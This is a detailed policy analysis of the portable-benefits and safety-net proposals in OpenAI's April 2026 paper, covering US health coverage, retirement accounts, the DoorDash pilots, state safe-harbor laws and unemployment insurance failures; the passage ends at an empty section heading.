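# Portable benefits, safety nets and access to AI in OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper

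## What OpenAI proposed in April 2026 and the American benefits system it would change

On 6 April 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, published a policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. The 13-page paper offers twenty ideas for how society could prepare for superintelligence. The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* reports that OpenAI uses that word for AI systems that outperform the smartest humans even when those humans have AI to help them. Industrial policy usually means state action to build up chosen industries, such as steel or computer chips. OpenAI extends the term to pensions, unemployment pay, working hours and taxes.

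OpenAI published the paper in its own name. A company newsletter issue from the same day, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, credits OpenAI's "policy and researcher teams" and describes each idea in one line. Eleven of the ideas are about an open economy, meaning broad access to AI, participation and shared prosperity. The other nine are about building a resilient society and mostly concern the safety and oversight of powerful AI systems.

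OpenAI's announcement, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and offers them as a starting point for discussion, not as draft legislation. The company also offered research grants of up to $100,000, and up to $1 million in credits for using its models, to people who would develop the ideas further. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that many readers wondered how far to trust the company's motives.

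### The ideas for workers

Seven of the eleven open-economy ideas directly concern workers or people who lose their work. OpenAI seldom specifies in its one-line summaries who would carry out an idea, but for most of the seven it is fairly clear who would have to act first.

Governments would have to take on three:

- Adaptive safety nets: get unemployment insurance, food aid and Social Security working properly at scale, then add cash, training and wage insurance (a temporary payment covering part of the gap between a lost wage and a lower new one) that expand when disruption from AI passes set thresholds.
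- Portable benefits: detach health cover, retirement savings and training from the employer, so that they follow the worker from job to job.
- Pathways into human-centered work: expand jobs in care, education and community services, and give direct support to people who look after family members.

Employers would have to act on two:

- Worker voice: give staff a formal say in how AI enters their workplace.
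- Efficiency dividends: pass on productivity gains from AI as higher pay, better benefits or shorter hours, including trials of a four-day week at full pay.

AI companies would share one with governments:

- Right to AI: treat affordable AI, and training in its use, as essential infrastructure.

The seventh idea, AI-first entrepreneurs, would help workers start AI-based businesses by providing small grants, model contracts and shared back-office services. The Decoder mentions worker organizations as possible go-betweens, but it is not obvious who would be responsible for the program.

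The safety-net proposal is the most complex. According to InvestmentNews' *OpenAI calls for taxing AI use to shore up fraying safety nets*, the extra programs would start without a new act of Congress once measures of AI-related job loss crossed defined limits, and would wind down as the labor market recovered.

This part of the paper places few demands on AI companies. Nearly all the help it proposes for workers whose jobs disappear depends on a legislature or an employer. Besides affordable access, The Decoder lists two demands on AI companies in the open-economy half: data centers should cover their own energy costs, and developers should help policymakers decide how to finance a Public Wealth Fund, a national investment fund whose returns could go to citizens. The other half contains firmer duties, including audits of the most capable models and company structures that commit developers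 to sharing AI's benefits.

### The argument for stepping in

OpenAI begins by defending markets, in a passage Gardels quotes at length in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The company writes that competition and open participation have raised living standards, and that in normal times there is a strong case for letting markets work on their own. It considers industrial policy useful when a new technology brings opportunities and risks that existing institutions aren't equipped to manage, and it expects superintelligence to be such a technology. It cites the industrial age as a precedent. After electricity, the combustion engine and mass production had remade the American economy, the reformers of the Progressive Era (roughly the 1890s to the 1910s) and the New Deal (Franklin Roosevelt's programs of the 1930s) created labor protections, safety standards and social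 insurance, and expanded schooling.

OpenAI's argument depends mostly on the claim that today's institutions will fail, and it gives two reasons. The first is that AI is improving quickly. AI systems have gone from tasks that take a person minutes to tasks that take hours, and the company expects them to reach projects that take months. The second is that the gains could go mostly to a few firms, and OpenAI names itself as one of them. If both happen and most households stop sharing in the gains from growth through their wages, a benefits system funded from wages would lose revenue just as more people needed it.

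The New Deal comparison gives the proposals limited support. It shows that a democracy can build large institutions after an economic shock, but it gives little guidance on which ones to build. Congress passed the Social Security Act in 1935, six years after the stock market crash, when unemployment was still in double figures. Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026) similarly judged that many of OpenAI's proposals would become politically viable only if disruption from AI were severe enough to scramble American political coalitions. This makes it hard to pass a safety net that expands automatically, because Congress has to write the rule before the disruption comes, when the pressure to pass it is weakest.

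### From training to income support

OpenAI's two earlier policy blueprints did not cover unemployment pay or pensions. *AI in America*, from January 2025, dealt with chips, data, energy, talent and winning a race against China. It asked for national rules in place of a patchwork of state ones, faster permits for AI infrastructure and federal backing for its financing. It argued that Britain had stunted its car industry with the 1865 Red Flag Act, which required someone to walk ahead of every car with a flag, while American officials built roads. *AI in America* used this history to argue that government's job was to clear the way for industry, whereas the April 2026 paper cited the New Deal.

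OpenAI's October 2025 workforce blueprint, *AI at Work*, came closer. In the foreword, Ronnie Chatterji, the company's chief economist, wrote that AI was so far "more enabler than replacer," but cited two warning signs: a Stanford working paper with some evidence that AI was reducing employment among early-career professionals, and an OpenAI test in which then-current models matched or beat human professionals on about half the tasks. Yet the remedies were nearly all about skills and hiring. They included certificates in AI use for 10 million Americans by 2030, a job-matching platform, training grants for small businesses and local "talent hubs" to coordinate courses with employers. These measures offered no further help to people who completed training but still found no job.

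In November 2025, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* said that the "fundamental socioeconomic contract" might have to change, but not how. The April 2026 paper was the first of these documents to describe how, with portable benefits, automatic safety nets, efficiency dividends, and tax and fund ideas to help pay for them. OpenAI had already argued for the Right to AI in August 2025, in Semafor's *To get AI right, it should be a right*, as a baseline comparable to electricity or clean water and not as a claim on the most advanced systems.

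Quartz's *OpenAI’s policy roadmap proposes ways to share AI wealth and support workers* pointed out that many of OpenAI's ideas had circulated in Congress and policy circles for years, usually among progressive lawmakers. It was unusual for a leading AI developer to propose them.

### How Americans get their benefits now

The benefits system that OpenAI wants to adapt came partly from the New Deal and partly, by accident, from the Second World War. Federal wartime controls held down wages but allowed insurance benefits, so employers began competing for staff with health plans. One example of a person who relies on this system is a bookkeeper who earns $60,000 a year at a mid-sized firm and then loses the job.

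Health insurance is the most urgent loss. Around 150 million Americans under 65 get cover through their own or a relative's employer. The employer's share of the premium is exempt from income and payroll tax, so a dollar of it buys more insurance than a dollar of taxed pay would. After a layoff, a federal law called COBRA generally lets the bookkeeper stay on the firm's plan for up to 18 months, but the firm can charge the full premium plus 2 percent, just as the salary stops. The main alternatives are a private plan from the marketplaces that the Affordable Care Act of 2010 set up, or Medicaid, the public program for people on low incomes, whose rules differ from state to state.

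Retirement savings are more portable. Social Security, the federal pension, already carries over from job to job. The bookkeeper probably also has a 401(k), a tax-favored savings account that the employer sponsors and often contributes to. After the layoff, the employer's contributions stop, but the bookkeeper keeps the balance, except for any employer money that requires longer service to keep.

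Unemployment insurance replaces part of a worker's lost wages for a limited time. It is a joint federal and state program that dates from the Social Security Act of 1935. The states run it and set their own weekly amounts, time limits and eligibility rules within a federal framework. Claimants must generally have earned enough in a recent period, have lost their job through no fault of their own and be looking for work. Most states pay benefits for up to 26 weeks, and several stop sooner. Dedicated taxes on employers fund almost all of the program. The federal tax is nominally 6 percent of the first $7,000 of each worker's annual pay, but a credit normally cuts it to 0.6 percent, or up to $42 per worker a year. State taxes, which vary by employer, pay for the regular benefits.

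The payroll tax, a separate levy, takes 6.2 percent of wages for Social Security, up to a ceiling of $184,500 in 2026, and 1.45 percent for Medicare, the health program mainly for people aged 65 and over. The employer pays the same again. On a $60,000 salary, the bookkeeper and the firm each pay $4,590. The money funds only Social Security and the hospital part of Medicare, while Medicaid and food aid draw on general tax revenue. If AI shifted national income from wages to profits, Social Security would lose revenue directly, whereas the effect on Medicaid and food aid would depend on how much of those profits income and corporate taxes captured. Because the safety net consists of several programs with separate budgets and different authorities in charge, no single vote can expand all of it.

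Now suppose the bookkeeper gives up looking for a post and goes freelance, clearing the same $60,000. The employer health plan and the retirement top-ups are gone. Unemployment insurance usually goes too, because no employer pays into it on a freelancer's behalf. And the bookkeeper now owes both halves of the payroll tax, about $8,500. (The sum falls short of double because the law applies the rate to 92.35 percent of profit.)

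Tying health and retirement plans to employers gives people a reason to stay in jobs they would otherwise leave. Even Nicastro (2026), in *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI*, a largely hostile piece in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, agrees with OpenAI that this harms workers by limiting their mobility. But under efficiency dividends, CFO Dive reports, OpenAI also wants companies to raise their retirement contributions and cover more of their employees' health costs. This would help employees while they have the job but make losing it more costly, which is the problem that portable benefits are supposed to solve.

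### Five questions for any proposal

Before a benefits proposal like this can pay anyone, someone must decide whom it covers, who funds it, who runs it, what starts and stops payments, and how to tell whether it works. For unemployment insurance, whatever its faults, all five of these are settled. The core of OpenAI's portable benefits proposal, as Nicastro quotes it, is a call for platforms that pool money from "multiple sources" into "standardized accounts attached to the individual, not the job."

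| Question | Unemployment insurance today | OpenAI's wording on portable benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it cover? | Employees with enough recent earnings who lose a job through no fault of their own | Open: "the individual," with no line between employees, freelancers and people out of work |
| Who pays? | Employers, through federal and state taxes | Half-answered: several sources, but no shares or rates |
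| Who runs it? | States, under federal rules | Open: "platforms," which could be public or private |
| What starts and stops it? | An approved claim starts it; a new job or the state's time limit ends it | Half-answered: the account outlives the job, but no rule covers when contributions begin or lapse |
| What counts as success? | The share of unemployed people who receive it, and the share of the old wage it replaces | Open |

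That leaves three questions open and two half-answered, and they have to be settled together. If the freelance bookkeeper has three clients and each pays a percentage of its invoices into the account, contributions fall in slow months, when the bookkeeper can least afford a health premium. Covering people between jobs therefore requires money from somewhere other than current work, probably from taxpayers, and public money brings a public say in who runs the accounts. The choice of measure also matters, because counting accounts opened, unlike counting months without health cover, would treat an empty account as a success.

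OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published in August, announced 14 grants. One went to the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, to design a person-based system covering retirement, health, leave, education, training and disability, and to identify the laws and technical changes it would need. The projects run for six months, and their results are due in 2027.

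## Setting up benefits that follow workers between jobs

OpenAI wants health care, retirement savings and training to follow workers from job to job, through platforms that pool contributions from several payers. Pooling here means gathering one person's money into an account in that person's name. Health care also needs the pooling that insurance provides, in which many people share risk and those who stay well pay for those who fall ill. An individual account can gather money without sharing risk in this way.

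### Job lock before and after the Affordable Care Act

LexisNexis' *State Lawmakers Taking More Interest in Portable Benefits for Gig Economy Workers* defines job lock as staying with an employer to avoid losing benefits. It is hard to measure because jobs with good insurance tend to be good in other ways, and people are slow to quit those anyway. In *Employment-Based Health Insurance and Job Mobility* (1994), the economist Brigitte Madrian tried to get around this by comparing married men who had only their own employer's plan with similar men who had a second source of cover, such as a wife's plan. She estimated that job lock cut voluntary departures by a quarter, from about 16 percent of workers a year to 12 percent.

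Kanika Kapur found a smaller effect using the same 1987 survey in *The Impact of Health on Job Mobility* (1998). Kapur tested whether insured men were more likely to stay in their jobs if their families had medical problems. Fear of losing insurance should have affected these families most, but the estimates were small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Both studies predate the Affordable Care Act. Since 2014, that law has barred insurers from rejecting applicants or charging them more because of their health. It also subsidized premiums for many households, paid states to open Medicaid to more low-income adults and, from 2010, let young adults stay on a parent's plan until they turned 26. These changes should have made it easier to leave a job, but early studies found little effect on job switching. James Bailey and Anna Chorniy, in *Employer-Provided Health Insurance and Job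 Mobility* (2016), found no evidence that the under-26 rule led young adults to change jobs more often. Angshuman Gooptu and colleagues, in *Medicaid Expansion Did Not Result in Significant Employment Changes or Job Reductions in 2014* (2016), found no significant change in job switching among low-income adults. Neither study focused on older workers with a chronic illness, among whom job lock should be worst.

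The law did more to stop insurers from refusing applicants than to make coverage affordable. The average premium for one person on an employer plan is $9,804 a year, according to the *2026 Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2026) from KFF, a health-policy research organization. The worker pays $1,672 and the employer pays $8,132. Anyone who leaves for freelance work loses the employer's share. Marketplace subsidies replace some of it for some people, but the larger subsidies that Congress introduced in 2021 expired at the end of 2025.

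Job lock affects people who could leave their jobs but don't. Workers who lose their jobs to AI are forced out instead, and portable benefits help them only if the benefits continue when no employer is paying in.

### Which benefits suit an account

Retirement savings are the benefit best suited to an account. A worker who puts in $1,800 a year for 30 years and earns 4 percent above inflation ends up with about $101,000 in today's money. Missing a year reduces the total but does not wipe it out. Much of the system needed already exists in states that run auto-IRAs, which enroll employees in an individual retirement account by default when their employer offers no plan. The Georgetown Center for Retirement Initiatives' *Portable Benefits and the Future of Retirement Access for Independent Workers* suggests that independent workers' clients could contribute to these accounts. It cites a federal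 count of 11.9 million Americans whose main job is independent work. The Center for American Progress' *Making Automated Savings Plans Available Nationwide Is a Critical Step Toward Real Retirement Security* urges Congress to expand the state programs into a national one.

A portable account is also a good way to fund training, though American states have barely tried it. Del Bene, in *Alabama Establishes Portable Benefit Accounts for Independent Contractors*, lists retirement plans and health, life and income-replacement insurance among the permitted uses, but not courses. France has gone much further, with a personal training account that stays with workers through job changes and unemployment. It generally credits a worker with €500 a year, up to €5,000, and is funded by a compulsory levy on employers. In 2024 the government began charging most users a fixed fee per course. The account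 has also attracted fraudsters, so a training account needs someone to check the courses as well as someone to hold the money.

The account works poorly for health care. Suppose 1,000 people have $1,800 each in an account, and ten of them each get a $150,000 hospital bill in the same year. The accounts hold $1.8 million in total, enough to cover the $1.5 million in bills, but nearly all of that money belongs to the other 990 people. Each of the ten can pay $1,800 and still owes $148,200. If all 1,000 had paid $1,500 into a common fund, it would have covered every bill.

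An account can still pay the premium for a plan that shares risk. The Affordable Care Act marketplaces sell such plans, which are already portable because the policy belongs to the person who buys it. But then the account is only a way to pay the premium, while the insurer spreads the risk and any subsidy lowers the buyer's cost.

Adusumilli concludes in *Portable Benefits and Multi-Employer Contribution* that platforms' own group insurance, like the kind employers offer, does not exist at scale in a legally settled form. One obstacle Adusumilli identifies is the federal law on workplace benefit plans, whose definition of a plan sponsor does not clearly fit a group of unrelated clients. Insurers that protect self-funded plans against very large claims also design their policies for employer groups, not for individuals with several clients.

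### What union plans do differently

Unions and employers solved much of this problem long ago in trades where people often change employers. Under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, a board with equal numbers from labor and management can run a joint benefit fund. Each employer that signs the union contract typically pays the fund a set amount for every hour worked, so a carpenter can work for five of these contractors in a year and stay on one health plan.

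Many construction plans also cover gaps between jobs through an hour bank. Suppose a plan requires 130 hours of work a month. A carpenter who works 170 hours banks the extra 40, and four such months more than cover a month without work. An hour bank comes much closer than a savings account to meeting a displaced worker's needs, because the banked hours keep the whole insurance policy in force.

Hour banks work well in ordinary slack periods, when some members are working while others wait. They would not work well if AI removed most of an occupation's work at once, because contributions would collapse just as members used up their banked hours. Union pension funds have already had a slower version of this problem. Central States, a Teamsters fund that covers many truck drivers, lost many of its contributing employers after Congress deregulated trucking in 1980. In 2022 it needed about $36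 billion of federal money to avoid deep pension cuts. A fund that covers many occupations is safer than a fund that covers one, which is a good reason not to leave the design to each industry.

The union model also needs a union contract, which most freelancers don't have. For car-service drivers, New York instead set up the Black Car Fund, which provides workers' compensation funded by a surcharge on fares. The Aspen Institute's *Designing Portable Benefits* suggests the fund as a template for legislators. It also describes a second route, in which states open existing public programs, such as paid family leave, to all workers. *Principles for Worker Centered Benefits* (2025), from Harvard Law School's Center for Labor and Just Economy, points out that the country already has universal, portable benefits, including Social Security.

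Gervis, Banks and Steward (2021) separate the goal of making benefits portable, so that they continue without interruption when someone changes jobs, from the goal of making them universal, so that they are open to everyone who works. For example, a union carpenter has a portable plan, but a non-union carpenter on the next site may have no benefits.

### Voluntary or required contributions

The recent state laws make contributions voluntary. Governing's *Why Independent Workers — and the Companies That Hire Them — Need Portable Benefits* (2026), an opinion piece by Liya Palagashvili and Jonathan Wolfson, presents this as a strength because a company can offer contributions as part of a contractor's pay, the worker chooses what to buy, and the state needs no new program. Georgia's law follows this pattern. Contractors opt in and can opt out at any time, according to the bill's official title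 in BillSponsor's *Georgia House Bill 987* (2026).

Companies have the most reason to offer voluntary contributions when workers are hard to find. They have the least reason when jobs are scarce, which is when workers would most need a safety net against AI-related job loss.

Bills in Massachusetts and New Jersey would require companies to contribute to benefits for gig workers, according to Bloomberg Government's *DoorDash-Backed Policy on Driver Benefits Spreads Across States* (2026). Uber told the outlet that it prefers a policy that would "require industry-wide participation," because drivers often earn through several apps.

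In California, drivers who split their work between apps can miss out on health benefits. Proposition 22, which voters approved in 2020, requires ride-hailing and delivery companies to pay a health stipend to qualifying drivers who average at least 15 hours a week on trips, with a larger stipend from 25 hours. Each company counts only its own hours and excludes waiting time, so a driver who averages 14 hours a week on each of two apps gets no stipend from either, despite working 28 hours in total. A contribution on every dollar earned, with no threshold, avoids this problem.

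Workers may bear much of the cost of a compulsory contribution even when the law requires employers or clients to pay it. In *The Incidence of Mandated Maternity Benefits* (1994), the economist Jonathan Gruber studied laws that made American employers' health plans cover childbirth. He found that the wages of the workers most likely to benefit fell by roughly the cost of the cover. Clients who must add 4 percent to a freelancer's invoice may likewise offer a lower fee next time. Having the money set aside would still be of some value to the worker, who might have paid for most of it.

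### What 4 percent buys

Suppose a freelancer has three clients who pay $25,000, $12,000 and $8,000 a year, and each adds 4 percent, the rate the delivery company DoorDash has used in its trials. The last column shows what each would have to add to cover the average employer-plan premium for one person.

| Payer | Paid to the worker | 4 percent contribution | Contribution needed for the full premium |
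|---|---|---|---|
| Client A | $25,000 | $1,000 | $5,447 |
| Client B | $12,000 | $480 | $2,614 |
| Client C | $8,000 | $320 | $1,743 |
| Total | $45,000 | $1,800 | $9,804 |

The $1,800 from the three clients covers about 18 percent of the premium. That is slightly more than the $1,672 an average employee pays toward single coverage, but it leaves the employer's much larger share unpaid. It is also less than the average deductible, the amount a patient pays before most coverage begins, which KFF puts at $1,955.

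To buy the whole policy, the clients would have to add about 21.8 percent. At 4 percent, a freelancer would have to earn about $245,000 to collect enough. If Client A replaces the freelancer with an AI system, contributions fall to $800 while the premium stays the same.

Premiums in the individual market vary with age and location, and a subsidy could let the $1,800 cover much more of the cost. Even so, contributions set as a percentage of pay are poorly suited to health insurance, because premiums don't fall when pay does. Union plans that charge by the hour work better, since a low-paid hour earns as much health coverage as a well-paid one. Percentages suit retirement savings, which aim to replace part of a worker's usual income.

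DoorDash's real accounts held far less than $1,800. In April 2024 DoorDash announced a six-month pilot in Pennsylvania that would give drivers money for health insurance, retirement and paid time off. *Portable Benefits for Gig-Workers*, by the Commonwealth Foundation, a free-market think tank in the state, reports that 4,400 drivers enrolled and received contributions equal to 4 percent of their pre-tip earnings. DoorDash later extended the pilot to March 2025 for active drivers, who accumulated nearly $400 on average over twelve months. At a 4 percent rate, that implies about $10,000 in pre-tip earnings. The top 10 percent of earners got more than $580 and the top 1 percent more than $1,000, according to DoorDash's *New Report Highlights the Impact of Portable Benefits Pilot Program in Pennsylvania* (2025).

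DoorDash's *Flexible Benefits for Flexible Work* (2025) reports about 5,500 participants in Georgia. Bloomberg Government reports that they built up an average of $163 in six months. At that rate, a year's total would equal about 3 percent of the average annual premium for single health coverage. Drivers in both states mostly used the money for emergency savings or time off, and relatively few used it for health care or retirement. Laura Padin of the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, called the results "glorified savings accounts."

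DoorDash views the results more favorably, reporting that two-thirds of the Pennsylvania drivers who had lacked benefits gained access to them and that 89 percent of drivers without earlier access felt more financially secure. The first figure is hard to reconcile with the balances, unless "access" means having any money at all to put toward a benefit. Drivers also chose whether to join, so the survey probably overrepresents people who liked the idea. DoorDash's *Maryland Portable Benefits Success Shows a Model For States to Follow* adds a third state to the company's case.

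The balances were small partly because most drivers worked few hours. DoorDash told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) that its drivers average less than four hours a week on deliveries and that most have other income that comes with benefits. A few hundred dollars may be a welcome extra for them. But the pilots mainly tested a supplement for part-timers, and OpenAI's idea has to work for people with no other source of benefits.

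### Who runs the accounts and how they are taxed

A private company, Stride, managed DoorDash's Georgia accounts, according to the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group. Private providers can compete on service, but fees matter a lot when balances are small. A charge of $3 a month would take 2 percent of a $1,800 annual contribution and 11 percent of the Georgia drivers' $163. One large administrator, public or private, could probably keep costs lower. The accounts need a common format no matter who runs them, because a company that hires 30 freelancers might otherwise have to deal with 30 providers.

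Premiums paid by employers are exempt from tax, but federal law generally treats a client's payment into a contractor's benefits account as income for the contractor. Freelancers can usually deduct health premiums when calculating their income tax, but not their payroll tax, which comes to about $254 on $1,800 of premiums. Alabama's deduction for contributions applies only to state income tax. Congress could give contractors the same exemption as employees, at some cost to the Treasury. An income-tax break would do little for the lowest-paid drivers, because they owe little income tax.

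### Whether paying in makes a company the employer

Employees have the right to a minimum wage and to unionize, and their employers pay into unemployment insurance for them. Independent contractors generally lack these protections. Regulators and courts classify workers by how they and the company deal with each other, and have traditionally treated benefits as a sign of employment. A company that helps with a contractor's insurance therefore risks lawsuits and penalties for misclassifying an employee as a contractor.

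The new state laws remove that risk through a protection that lawyers call a safe harbor. Georgia's law is typical. Bloomberg Tax's *Georgia Enables Gig Worker Benefit Funds Without Status Change* (2026) reports that the bill Governor Brian Kemp signed on 11 May 2026 prevents a contribution to a portable account from being a factor in deciding a worker's status.

Utah passed the first such law in 2023, and Tennessee and Alabama followed in 2025. Mercer's *Roundup of selected state health developments, first-quarter 2026* (2026) records a Wyoming law, and Mercer's second-quarter roundup (2026) adds Georgia and Louisiana, bringing the total to at least six states. *States Lead the Way on Portable Benefits and Flexible Work* (2026), by Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that promoted the bills, reports that the legislatures of Idaho, Kansas and West Virginia also passed versions.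 Some lists mistakenly include Wisconsin, where Governor Tony Evers vetoed the bill in 2025.

A state safe harbor doesn't bind the federal tax and labor agencies, which apply their own tests. Two bills in Congress would create a federal version: Senator Bill Cassidy's Unlocking Benefits for Independent Workers Act and Representative Kevin Kiley's Modern Worker Security Act. Kiley's bill passed a committee vote in 2025, according to Adusumilli, and federal versions were still pending in February 2026. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by the end of its term in early January 2027 will lapse. In November 2026, The Fulcrum's *Gig Workers Need a Portable Safety Net* argued for "Individual Security Accounts" for gig workers and other contractors.

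### The dispute over contractors

Free-market writers mostly like the idea. Nicastro, whose *Reason* article attacks OpenAI's tax and safety-net proposals, counts portable benefits among the paper's "positives." Nicastro does not discuss who should pay for them. Voluntary accounts would fit the article's general outlook, but compulsory contributions or public subsidies probably would not. OpenAI could therefore lose this support once it specifies how the benefits would be funded.

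Labor advocates worry about what companies get in return for small contributions. Padin argues that Uber, Lyft and DoorDash already misclassify their drivers, and that the accounts are a weak substitute for employee benefits. Evers objected that Wisconsin's bill locked drivers into contractor status without guaranteeing them benefits. A critic of the Pennsylvania pilot called half-measures "a Band-Aid" in comments to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

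Supporters reply that the bills don't change the tests for who counts as an employee. Patrice Onwuka of the Independent Women's Forum, who drafted model legislation, told Bloomberg Government that the bills rely on each state's existing definitions. Supporters also argue that many people want to be contractors. DoorDash's *New Report Showcases The Promise Of Portable Benefits Savings Program For Dashers* found that participants preferred to remain contractors with access to portable benefits by six to one. Those participants had volunteered for a program DoorDash was funding, so the margin among all drivers could be quite different.

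A standard safe harbor doesn't change the definition of an employee, as Onwuka says, but it does remove one piece of evidence that a misclassified worker could use in court. How much that matters depends on how often benefits decide such cases, and neither side has produced numbers. Some bills go further than a standard safe harbor. Padin objected that a Florida proposal tied the accounts to a classification test under which being paid by the job could be enough to make someone a contractor.

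Requiring the same contribution for employees and contractors could narrow the dispute. Companies would then save less by using contractors, although they would still save on the minimum wage and unemployment insurance. The payment would also not be evidence of a worker's status. Some unions and driver groups have already moved from fighting for employee status to seeking better pay and protections for contractors. California and Massachusetts now have laws that let drivers who are contractors bargain collectively.

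### The case for public health insurance

Supporters of public health insurance would cover health care through a public plan rather than through portable benefits. If everyone had this cover, nobody would need an employer, three clients or a full hour bank to see a doctor, and displaced workers would stay covered even if no one paid into an account for them again. None of OpenAI's twenty ideas would create such a plan.

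The usual objections are higher taxes and distrust of government. Nicastro cites the debts of state and local pension plans and Social Security's approaching shortfall as reasons not to put the government in charge of more money. The tax increase would be large. In *How CBO Analyzes the Costs of Proposals for Single-Payer Health Care Systems* (2020), the Congressional Budget Office estimated that five versions of a single public plan would raise federal health subsidies by $1.5 trillion to $3 trillion in 2030. Total national health spending would change much less, from a $0.7 trillion decrease to a $0.3 trillion increase, because most of the new federal money would replace premiums and bills that people and employers already pay.

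Portable accounts would still be useful alongside public insurance. The freelancer's $1,800 could all go to retirement and training, where an account works well and a year of low income does much less harm.

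## Repairing unemployment insurance before expanding it

Before adding new safety-net programs, OpenAI wants the existing ones to be "fully functional and responsive at scale."

Unemployment insurance is usually the first program a displaced worker turns to, and it falls far short of that standard. The National Employment Law Project's *UI Benefits Have Not Kept Up with the Rise in Unemployment* (2026) reports that 1.85 million people were receiving state benefits in late February 2026, when 7.57 million were unemployed. The recipiency rate, the share of unemployed people who receive unemployment insurance, was therefore about 24 percent.

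Some of the other 76 percent are graduates looking for a first job, people returning to work after raising children, or people who quit. Congress never designed the program for most of them, but many people it was meant to cover also receive no benefits.

### From layoff to first payment

If the $60,000 bookkeeper loses the job, unemployment payments don't start automatically. The bookkeeper has to apply to the state, and many people never do. *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, from Equitable Growth, a Washington think tank that studies inequality, cites a 2022 Bureau of Labor Statistics finding that almost 75 percent of potentially eligible unemployed people had not applied. "Potentially eligible" is a broad category here, covering unemployed people who had worked in the previous year, including some who had quit. Still, the most common reason for not applying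 was that people thought they didn't qualify, and some of them were surely wrong.

The state then checks past earnings. Most states count the first four of the last five completed calendar quarters, which leaves out the most recent work. Someone who started a first job in January 2026 and lost it in September would have worked for eight months, but only January to March would count. The claim would fail in most states because they require earnings in more than one quarter. Many states now let such a person use the latest four completed quarters instead, which would add April to June and could make the person eligible.

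Next the state asks why the job ended, and the former employer can contest the worker's account. It has a financial reason to do so, because states generally raise a firm's tax rate when more of its former workers collect benefits. The bookkeeper's layoff clearly qualifies, but someone who resigned to look after a sick parent may get nothing, depending on the state.

A freelance bookkeeper usually fails the earnings check for unemployment insurance because she has no employer-reported wages on record. Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance* puts the number of self-employed workers, including independent contractors, at about 16.5 million in 2025.

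Workers whose claims are approved may still wait weeks for their first payment. Under federal standards, states should send at least 87 percent of first payments within 14 days of the end of the first week for which they owe benefits, or within 21 days if the state has no unpaid waiting week. In both cases, a payment can arrive four weeks after the layoff and still count as on time. In recent years, states have met the deadline for roughly 80 percent of first payments. Many households would struggle to wait four weeks. In a 2025 Federal Reserve survey that Equitable Growth cites, 37 percent of respondents couldn't have covered a $400 purchase with cash or its equivalent.

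### How much the states pay

The replacement rate, the benefit as a share of the old wage, averages roughly 40 percent for recipients. NELP reports that weekly maximums range from $235 in Mississippi to $1,152 in Washington state. Florida and Arkansas stop paying after 12 weeks instead of the usual 26. The bookkeeper, who earned $1,154 a week, could collect very different amounts in three of these states.

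| State | Weekly benefit | Replacement rate | Maximum weeks | Most the bookkeeper could collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | $275 | 24% | 12 | $3,300 |
| Mississippi | $235 | 20% | 26 | $6,110 |
| Washington | $577 | 50% | 26 | $15,002 |

In Florida, the full entitlement is worth less than three weeks of the worker's old salary. Equitable Growth gives an even lower figure, reporting that Florida and Arizona replace less than 15 percent of average weekly wages. That seems too low for Florida, where someone earning the average wage would normally qualify for the weekly maximum of $275, about a fifth of that wage.

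Florida's unemployment rate rose from 3.4 to 4.3 percent during 2025, yet the number of people receiving unemployment benefits fell by 12.8 percent. In Arkansas, Arizona and West Virginia, the number of recipients fell by more than 20 percent while unemployment rose by about half a percentage point. In Oregon, where unemployment also rose, the number of recipients grew by 18 percent. NELP takes this as a sign that many state programs are failing a basic test. Slow hiring is probably part of the explanation, since it leaves graduates unemployed without causing layoffs. The Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2026) recorded 215,000 new claims in the first week of July, which is low. But slow hiring alone doesn't explain why the number of recipients rose in Oregon and fell in Florida.

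### The emergency programs of 2020 and 2021

During the pandemic, new unemployment claims jumped from 211,000 a week to 6.6 million, nearly ten times the previous record, according to Evermore (2026) in *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn’t*. In March 2020 Congress created three temporary programs. One covered freelancers and others whom regular insurance excluded, one added weeks of benefits, and one added $600 to every weekly payment. In all, 53 million people received $850 billion, or about $16,000 each.

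The programs reached far more people than regular insurance does. Equitable Growth reports that recipiency rose to as much as 88 percent nationally, with 90 percent in California but only 25 percent in Florida. The national figure is probably too high, because the counts included back payments and fraudulent claims. Even so, it suggests that the rules are a large part of why recipiency is normally low, since freelancers and people with short work histories applied when Congress made them eligible.

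Payment was much slower. Nearly every state computer system crashed in April 2020, and by June states were sending little more than half of first payments within three weeks. Congress wanted to replace about all of a typical worker's lost pay, but many states couldn't calculate a percentage for each person with their old software, so everyone got the same $600. Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra, in *US Unemployment Insurance Replacement Rates During the Pandemic* (2020), estimated that 76 percent of eligible workers could collect more than they had earned at work.

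By May 2020 organized criminals were filing claims in other people's names. Posing as a freelancer was easy because there were no employer wage records to check and Congress at first let applicants vouch for their own earnings. Some states stopped all payments, including those to honest claimants, while they worked out how to block the criminals. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, estimated in 2023 that fraud accounted for $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11 to 15 percent of total benefits.

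Confusing rules hurt honest claimants too. Several states had asked freelancers only once whether COVID-19 had put them out of work. The Labor Department later told these states that they needed a reason for every week claimed. The states then asked about claims that were months old and had to treat people who didn't reply as overpaid, including those who never received the request.

Temporary programs also kept running out. In August 2020 President Trump created a replacement top-up by memorandum, and when its money ran out on 5 September, fewer than half the states had started paying it. In December Congress extended the main programs so late that states paused benefits to reprogram their systems. Evermore compares adding partial fixes to today's system to building a house on a broken foundation. That supports OpenAI's decision to put repair first, but it also means that the expansion could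 fail if Congress rushes the repairs.

### Choosing what to repair

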